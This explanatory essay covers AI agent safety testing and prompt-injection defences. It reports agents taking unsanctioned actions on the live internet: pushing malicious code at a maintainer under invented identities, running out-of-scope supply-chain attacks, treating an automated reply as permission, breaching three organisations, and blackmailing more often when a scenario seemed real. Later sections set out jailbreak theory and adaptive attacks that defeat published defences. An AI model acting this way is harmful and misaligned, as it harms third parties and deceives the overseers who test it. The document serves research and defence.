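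Days after these results came out, agents in another AISI test began to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, with seven models, on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity, were off so that AISI could measure the models' capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

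Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. These percentages are rough because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

Even so, Mythos 5 stayed in bounds in most of its runs. Models pick tokens partly at random, and each early choice becomes part of the context for later ones, so runs can diverge. If each run really had an independent 21% chance of going out of bounds, a tester who watched five runs would see nothing wrong about 31% of the time.

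AISI reports that in a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. That probably encouraged it to look elsewhere, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover what they could do with the open internet. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which means the testers were relying on the models' dispositions where the prompt gave no rules.

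AISI later studied the same kind of behaviour in a full simulation, where no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, again with the cyber classifiers off. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets by compromising software they rely on. Astra completed one against targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI reworded the instructions to limit the scope explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

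Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Developers work hard to instil the disposition to ask before acting, but it gave no protection here because no one with authority was there to answer.

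The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may partly reflect skill, because the figures count completed attacks and exclude any that a weaker model might have started but failed to finish. Astra is the better attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

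OpenAI's own test of the same tendency suggests the opposite. The company built the test in response to its agents breaking into Hugging Face. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. The results, from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, appear below next to AISI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of going beyond the assigned scope | 48.2% | 0.0% |
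| AISI's simulation, completed attacks on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's test alone would suggest that Astra had solved the problem of going beyond its scope, while AISI's alone would suggest that it had made the problem worse. The tests measure somewhat different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to stay in scope in situations like the company's own test, but not in those like AISI's. Whatever the cause, Astra stays within its scope in one setting and not in the other. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in browsing and office work, which may well be true too. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

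### What a model takes its situation to be

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security explains that a configuration mistake had left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the evaluations dated back to April.

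One explanation is that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A model given a hacking task and a network to practise on has good reason to expect that whatever it can reach belongs to the test. If so, the models may have had the disposition their developer wanted, which was to attack the systems in the exercise and leave others alone, but been mistaken about which systems were in the exercise. The other explanation is that the output contained signs that the systems were real and the models continued anyway, which would be a failure of the disposition itself. The organisations suffer the same breach either way, but the remedies differ, because more training against unauthorised attacks would help with the second kind of failure and do little for the first.

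Even with full transcripts, it is hard to tell whether an agent believed its situation was real or simulated. AISI describes its evidence on whether the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario as "a mixed picture". Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as calling it uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. The agent seems to have targeted a software project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to its task. Later, according to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to delay a comment from a second account so that the comment would look independent. That looks like an attempt to fool a human reader, though an agent that believed the maintainers were simulated might have planned the same thing.

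A simple formula shows why this uncertainty matters for testing. Let $t$ be the chance that the model treats its situation as a test. Let $p_T$ be the chance that it takes a given harmful action when it does, and $p_R$ the chance when it treats the situation as real. The overall rate is then

$$p = t\,p_T + (1-t)\,p_R$$

Evaluations tend to have a high $t$, so they mostly measure $p_T$. If the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, $p_T$ is lower than $p_R$ and the evaluation makes the model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an older model, Claude Opus 4, had the opportunity to blackmail an executive in an invented company. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the researchers sorted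 the runs by what the model wrote, so something else about those runs could have influenced both the statement and the blackmail.

A hacking exercise can overstate how readily a model would attack targets it recognises as real. Attacking a simulated company is harmless and is what the tester asked for, so a model may attack more freely when it takes the targets to be simulated. The danger is that it could mistake a real network for an exercise. Simulation awareness, which AISI names as the main limitation of its Astra results, could have raised or lowered the 29.2% figure. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

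Testers can try to make their environments more convincing, but models are good at identifying the environment they are running in. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in a sandbox on its research platform, had identified the institute by name and inferred one operator's identity, despite countermeasures. OpenAI monitors Astra for a related behaviour, reasoning about how someone will grade or reward its answer. Such reasoning is useful evidence when it appears, but a model's output can depend on cues that don't appear in its written reasoning.

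A developer might instead train the model to treat every system as real unless it has proof to the contrary. This default would have been right for the Claude models in the misconfigured evaluations, but it would make the model worse at authorised security work, where the only available proof is often a sentence in the prompt. If the model accepts such a sentence as proof, an attacker can write one. For example, the stranger's email to the mail assistant could claim that the request is part of a security drill and that the outside address belongs to the testers. A model that relaxes its rules during drills would then have to judge the claim from a context that the attacker helped to write.

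Even without an attacker, operators can get the facts wrong. Besides the mistakes with Anthropic's network and AISI's task prompt, AISI misconfigured a router in the simulated company network that Astra broke into, which let the model reach protected services without first compromising the machines in front of them. Organisations that specialise in testing made these three mistakes within a few months, which suggests that ordinary companies will make similar ones.

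### Variation that somebody wants

Defenders of trained safeguards can fairly reply that a model ought to behave differently in different contexts. A professional hired to test a company's defences needs help with tasks that the model should refuse to do for a stranger, so a model that gave both the same answer would be either useless to the professional or dangerous when used by the stranger. AISI could turn off the cyber classifiers because the developers trust it as a tester, and OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged.

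This is a good reply to anyone who treats all variation as a defect, but it doesn't apply to most of the cases above. Nobody decided that an assistant should miss more phishing when its prompt mentions a busy boss, or that a harmful request should be more likely to succeed in Zulu. One can separate intended from unintended variation by asking whether the person responsible for the policy would say they had intended the difference in behaviour. Both kinds appear under AISI's rewritten instructions. If a clearer scope makes Astra attack outside targets less often, the model is responding to an authorised instruction as it should. The attacks that remain are run-to-run variation that AISI did not ask for.

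Security also depends on who can trigger the condition that changes the model's behaviour. A developer can tie a tester's extra permissions to an account, so that a stranger would have to steal the account to get them. If the model instead grants them to anyone who writes "I am an authorised tester", the difference in treatment is still intended, but an attacker can get the permissions simply by making that claim.

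The mail assistant should send the contract when its user asks and withhold it when a stranger asks. It is taught to rank instructions by source so that it makes this distinction. Whether the stranger succeeds should not depend on the language of the email, the length of the thread or a line about efficiency that the IT department added to the system message.

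## What tests can establish about a disposition

Before a company lets the mail assistant handle real contracts, it will want evidence that the assistant won't forward them to strangers. Suppose its testers send 1,000 emails with planted instructions and the assistant ignores every one. That is a good result, but a model that fails on average once in 2,000 such emails would probably achieve it too.

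### Counting failures

If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less plausible a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians draw the line where a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, its failure rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar messages. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests cannot establish that. Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face.

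An attacker who can try repeatedly turns a small rate into a large risk. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 1,000 clean tests, $p$ could still be 0.3%, which would give the attacker a 26% chance with 100 attempts and a 95% chance with 1,000.

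Together, the two formulas give the number of tests a company needs. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 1% chance of success, $p$ has to be below about 0.01%, and supporting that claim takes 30,000 tests without a failure. The company has to send about 300 times as many emails as the attacker. For the spammer who writes to 100,000 assistants, it would need 30 million such tests.

### Software that is too reliable to test

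Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear in a test of one copy, and 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies at once.

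Bridge builders avoid such waits by testing under heavier loads than the bridge will ever carry, since a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually has no equivalent of load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. The same is true of language models, so a model that resists a long, cunning attack may still fail against a short, clumsy one.

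Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester should believe after a clean run. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it work for $t_0$ hours, the chance that it works for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. A tester who already trusts the program can expect more. In the simplest version of the formula, that trust counts as $b$ hours of clean running, so after $t_0$ clean hours of testing the program has an even chance of lasting another $b + t_0$ hours. A tester who claims an even chance of a million more hours after testing for 1,000 is relying on prior trust for 999,000 of them.

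Such a belief needs its own support. A developer might argue that its training method has worked on every earlier model. If the method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and nothing else is known about it, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ chance that it will succeed next time, or 87.5% after six successes. Even that figure is valid only if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

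Fixing each failure as it appears helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it again. This matters even more for language models, because developers usually repair them by further training, which can change behaviour unrelated to the original failure. GPT-4o, for example, became hostile in unrelated conversations after it was trained to write insecure code.

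The prospects are better for the mail assistant because it doesn't need the reliability of a flight system, and a company can test it much faster than real time by running many copies on prepared emails. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that such testing shifts the doubt to whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program that judges the results is right. For language models, the judge is often another language model. If it detects only half of the failures, 1,000 apparently clean tests allow a failure rate of up to 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

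### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures doesn't show whether a model came close to complying with a request it refused. A tester can measure how close by running the same request many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the share of a request's runs that produce the behaviour. This is the $p(x)$ from the beginning, measured for one input at a time.

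Their method uses these probabilities to estimate how bad the worst request will be in a much larger collection. The tester measures, say, 1,000 requests and takes the ten with the highest probabilities. Each probability $p$ is converted to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample tend towards one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel, in which the score of the worst request among $n$ rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

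$$\psi_{\max}(n) \approx c + d \ln n$$

The tester fits the constants $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 requests works 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will work about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. The developer can act on that forecast before anyone has sent 100,000 requests.

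The forecasts were fairly good on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also tested the method on operators' prompts, using 100,000 generated system messages for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They predicted the highest probability of a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, that any of these messages would produce on a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

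A company could use this method to find out whether the wording of its system message is likely to cause trouble that a small trial would miss. The company would still need test requests that resemble the real ones, because Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution. They also assume that nobody adapts requests to the model, and their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set.

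### When the attacker chooses the inputs

That assumption is often reasonable for accidents. The lawyer's name resembles a colleague's by coincidence, so a company can estimate how often such mix-ups will happen by testing the assistant on a fair sample of its own mail.

An attacker has no reason to choose wordings at random, as a tester might. Imagine that there are a million ways to word the stranger's request, that 100 of them always work and that the rest never do. A tester who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and would then conclude from the $3/n$ rule that at most 0.3% of wordings work. That is correct, since the real share is 0.01%. But the bound only applies to wordings chosen at random, and an attacker who finds one of the 100 will succeed with every email.

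The formula for repeated attempts fails for a related reason, which is that it uses the same $p$ every time. An attacker who sees how the assistant reacted can change the next email. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. If the attacker learns something from each failure, the later values of $p_i$ may be much larger than the first. If the attacker keeps resending an email that never works, they are all zero. A test with single attempts measures only $p_1$.

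### Whether a working attack always exists

All this matters only if there is a wording that works. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions there always is. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

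The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad source before the model has read anything, and good training makes it tiny. Once the model has a prompt $s$ to continue, the weights shift towards whichever source was more likely to have written that prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad source become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources stay distinguishable, in the sense that each sentence from the bad source multiplies these odds by at least $e^{\beta}$ on a suitable average, for some fixed $\beta > 0$. After $n$ such sentences the odds grow by a factor of about $e^{\beta n}$, which eventually outweighs any $\alpha > 0$, however small.

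To state the result, they score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source averages at most some negative score $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there is then a prompt after which the whole model averages less than $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number of sentences that suffices is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

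Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour rarer hardly lengthens the prompt. From experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add at most one and a half sentences.

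Some common precautions make the attacker write more. If the operator puts a well-behaved text at the start of the context, the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the context and favour the good source. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best adds only $\ln(n)/\beta$ sentences to the sufficient length. None of these precautions changes the conclusion, although the results for the first two need further assumptions.

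The theorem covers a behaviour only if the model's output has a component that keeps producing it sentence after sentence, so a non-zero probability is not enough. A program that ignores its input and prints an insult once in a billion sentences has no such component, and no prompt can make the insult more likely. Attacks are possible because real models adjust to their context. Many-shot jailbreaking worked in much the way the theorem describes, with each invented exchange making it more plausible that the text was the record of an assistant that complies.

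It is unknown whether a real model contains a component that meets all the conditions. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract one, so they used separate copies of a model, fine-tuned to behave badly, as stand-ins. Text from the stand-ins made Llama 2 13B chat, an old and fairly small model, behave badly after a few sentences. That supports the theory for the two traits they tested, which concerned agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, but forwarding a contract is a different sort of behaviour. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, so it does not show that an attacker could steer an agent through a multi-step task.

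Real products limit prompt length, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that such limits might in theory act as a guardrail. The guardrail would be weak, because their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work. A limit of a few sentences would also make the mail assistant useless. The theorem is better read as a warning against treating rare behaviour as impossible. It does not establish how hard a working prompt is to find, and it does not apply to software outside the model that blocks the resulting action.

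### What a certificate proves

Some researchers try to prove that no attack exists within a limited set. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind to a given input will alter the outcome. This is a security guarantee for a set $A$ of possible attacks that contains only inputs close to the given one.

*Erase-and-check*, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), is a fairly simple example. It defends against an attacker who adds text to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. If the added text comes at the end, the method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a set limit, such as 20. It runs the filter on every version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one version is the original request, so the method catches every such attack on a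 request that the filter recognises as harmful without the added text.

This takes 21 checks. If the 20 added tokens could be anywhere in a 120-token prompt, there would be about $3 \times 10^{22}$ ways to remove them. The paper names running time as the method's main limitation. The certificate also does not cover attacks that reword the request itself.

Other certificates rely on randomness. Suppose a program makes many copies of a prompt, hides each token with a probability of 90% and runs a detector on every copy. If an attacker changes five tokens, all five will be hidden in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the copies. The detector's input on those copies is the same as before the change, so the attack can affect at most 41% of the copies. If the detector flagged 95% of the copies of the original prompt, it will flag at least 54% of the copies of the altered one, which is still a majority. With six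 changed tokens, the minimum drops to 48%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

The program has to estimate the 95% by sampling, which takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight powerful graphics processors. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence for its own prompt. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 50 held would be about 61%, and the paper gives no joint guarantee for all of them.

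*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) aims to certify robustness to changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. It reports certificates that take less computation and prove more than earlier ones. This helps a filter that has to recognise a known harmful request when it is reworded. It helps the mail assistant much less, because the stranger writes the whole email, so there is no original version from which the attack differs by five tokens or a few synonyms.

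### What adaptive attackers have found

Without a proof, the best available test is to have someone try hard to break the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports such attempts on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

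Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better texts. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model during the attack. Because automated graders can be fooled, the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

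| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark parts of the text, or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on marked data fields | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model against injections | 96% |
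| Four learned filters | Screen the text for attacks | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed in every case. These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing them with the results of earlier tests is more informative. MetaSecAlign, a successor to the SecAlign method described earlier, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark, which on its own would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. But it let through 96% of the attacks designed against it.

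The team also held a public competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, including 265 against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. It is still fair, because a defence used on the internet has to withstand the most capable person who attacks it.

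An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

Many of the 12 defences were academic methods trained on prepared attacks, so these results do not mean that an adaptive attacker would beat today's leading models 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only where it generated new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI's training of Astra against GPT-Red is closer to that approach.

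More recent models did better in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read the defender's earlier replies and change its approach, while the defender had no memory of earlier attempts. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds. Part of this increase would occur even if the attacker learned nothing, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. The figures therefore show that single-attempt tests are misleading, but they are weaker evidence that adapting caused the increase.

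The same benchmark shows that an overall rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. If every scenario counted equally, that one accounts for about a third of all successful attacks on Opus. The overall rate would badly mislead a company whose product resembled that scenario. The choice of attacker also matters, because three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

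### Are these attackers realistic?

A defender can object that nobody attacks a mail assistant this way. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power, and when they attacked learned filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who sends an email sees no score and may not get a reply. Dozens of failed attempts would also leave traces in the operator's logs.

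Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not what resources it takes to break them. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, because designs leak and computing gets cheaper. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rely on the attacker's limited computing power, as encryption does, but not ones that a cluster of processors can defeat in a day.

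Their results also give some evidence about weaker attackers. The competition participants succeeded in every case, even though they had only limited information and feedback. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy helped a little.

If the mail assistant is a commercial product, an attacker can buy a copy, test thousands of emails on it in private and send victims only the one that works. An attack that takes $10,000 of computing to find costs ten cents per mailbox when sent to 100,000 mailboxes. The attack may fail, however, if the victims' assistants have different system messages or tools from the attacker's copy.

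The objection is stronger where the attacker cannot obtain a copy and has little to gain. An assistant that a small firm built for its own use, with close monitoring and nothing very valuable in its files, may never face anyone willing to spend a week attacking it. Nasr and colleagues accept that even the filters they defeated can stop unsophisticated attacks. A test with a stated budget is informative for such a firm, because if skilled testers with the same access as a stranger fail for a week, most strangers will probably give up sooner. A law firm that holds the contracts for a large merger has to expect more persistent attackers.

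## Architectures that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

A persistent attacker will probably find some wording that the model obeys. Developers can prepare for this by having one model read emails from strangers without access to any tools, and a separate model call the tools without ever reading those emails.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models and a controller, which is an ordinary program. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, the quarantined model reads text from outside, and the controller runs the tools and stores the results. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the controller gets from the quarantined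 model and stores as `$VAR2`. The controller displays `$VAR2` when the privileged model requests it. The privileged model sees only the variable names, with one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

The stranger's line can still make the quarantined model write a false summary. It might also leak a confidential message from the morning's mail through the web address of an image, as in the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. Willison would therefore allow links and images only from approved sites. He also warned that a summary could persuade the user to paste private text into a website, and that the protection would fail if a programming mistake let outside text reach the privileged model. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build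 and makes the assistant worse to use.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another weakness. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then makes the tool calls the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

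### The mail assistant under CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' answer is a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains with examples. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program. For "summarise this morning's messages", the program might look like this:

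```
messages = get_emails(since="today")
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise these messages", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any model reads the mail. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the messages, including the stranger's. When the interpreter runs the second line, the quarantined model reads the instruction to forward the contract.

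In an ordinary assistant, the planted instruction could lead directly to a call to the send-mail tool. Under CaMeL, the interpreter stores whatever the quarantined model writes as text in `summary`. If the model obeys the planted instruction and writes a correctly formatted command to send the contract, the user sees the command in the summary, but the interpreter doesn't execute it. The interpreter takes commands only from the program, which has no line that sends mail. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can only alter the value of a variable.

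A request that does involve sending something is harder to protect. Suppose the user writes, "Send Anna the contract. Her address is in the merger thread," and the stranger has gotten a message into that thread.

```
thread = get_thread("merger")
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find Anna's address", thread,
                                output_schema=EmailStr)
contract = get_file("contract.pdf")
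send_email(recipient=address, attachment=contract)
```

The output schema forces the quarantined model to return only an email address, but that doesn't help here because the attacker's address is a valid one. CaMeL instead relies on a label (a "capability") that the interpreter attaches to each value to record where the value came from and who may read it. Since `address` comes from `thread`, its label lists outside mail as a source. The label on `contract` might allow only the company's staff to read the contract.

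Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a small Python function. The policy might allow the call only if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses and has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the interpreter either blocks the call or asks the user to approve it. In computer security terms, the interpreter is a reference monitor.

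### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that outside text cannot add tool calls to the program, and that data goes only where the policies allow. Both properties hold whatever the quarantined model outputs, so nobody has to estimate how often that model resists an injection.

The guarantees hold only if the user's request is trustworthy, which it isn't if the user pastes in text from a malicious website. The interpreter must also track labels correctly, the policies must be right, and no tool may offer a way around the interpreter. The design doesn't protect against the privileged model's mistakes. If the model confuses two colleagues called Anna, and the policy allows sending the contract to any colleague, the contract will go to the wrong Anna.

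The privileged model can write a program that lets an attacker choose actions again. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tool ran. With the policies switched off, an injection in the file succeeded.

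Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracked labels. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer string, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. It also missed information revealed by branches that don't run. For example, a program might set a public variable to "true" and change it to "false" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value reveals something about the balance. The loop that retries failed programs also lies outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. An outsider can't directly insert such a program, because the privileged model writes it from the user's request. But a guarantee has to cover every program that model might write, including ones that leak information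 by accident.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing a secret does not change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. It cannot establish that the data was labelled correctly at the start or that the policies are sensible.

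Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks each call only when the program reaches it, partly because some of the facts it needs are unavailable earlier. *CaMeLoT* adds checks before the program runs, using temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without its policies, and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. Each agent tried each of the 16 tasks three times.

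| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

For CaMeL, the attack figures include only runs that finished. CaMeL kept its separate models and fixed program even with the policies off, so these figures do not compare it with an ordinary agent. They suggest that this separation stopped nearly all the attacks and the policies stopped the rest, while making about half of the achievable tasks impossible. Garby and colleagues explain that the separation did so well because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or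 file that a program for the user's task would never include.

An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other 47 combinations, so the policies matter more than the small difference in attacks suggests. The drop in completed tasks is also uncertain, because each CaMeL figure has a margin of error of over 20 percentage points. But TypeGuard, another system with comparable policies, had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them enabled, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

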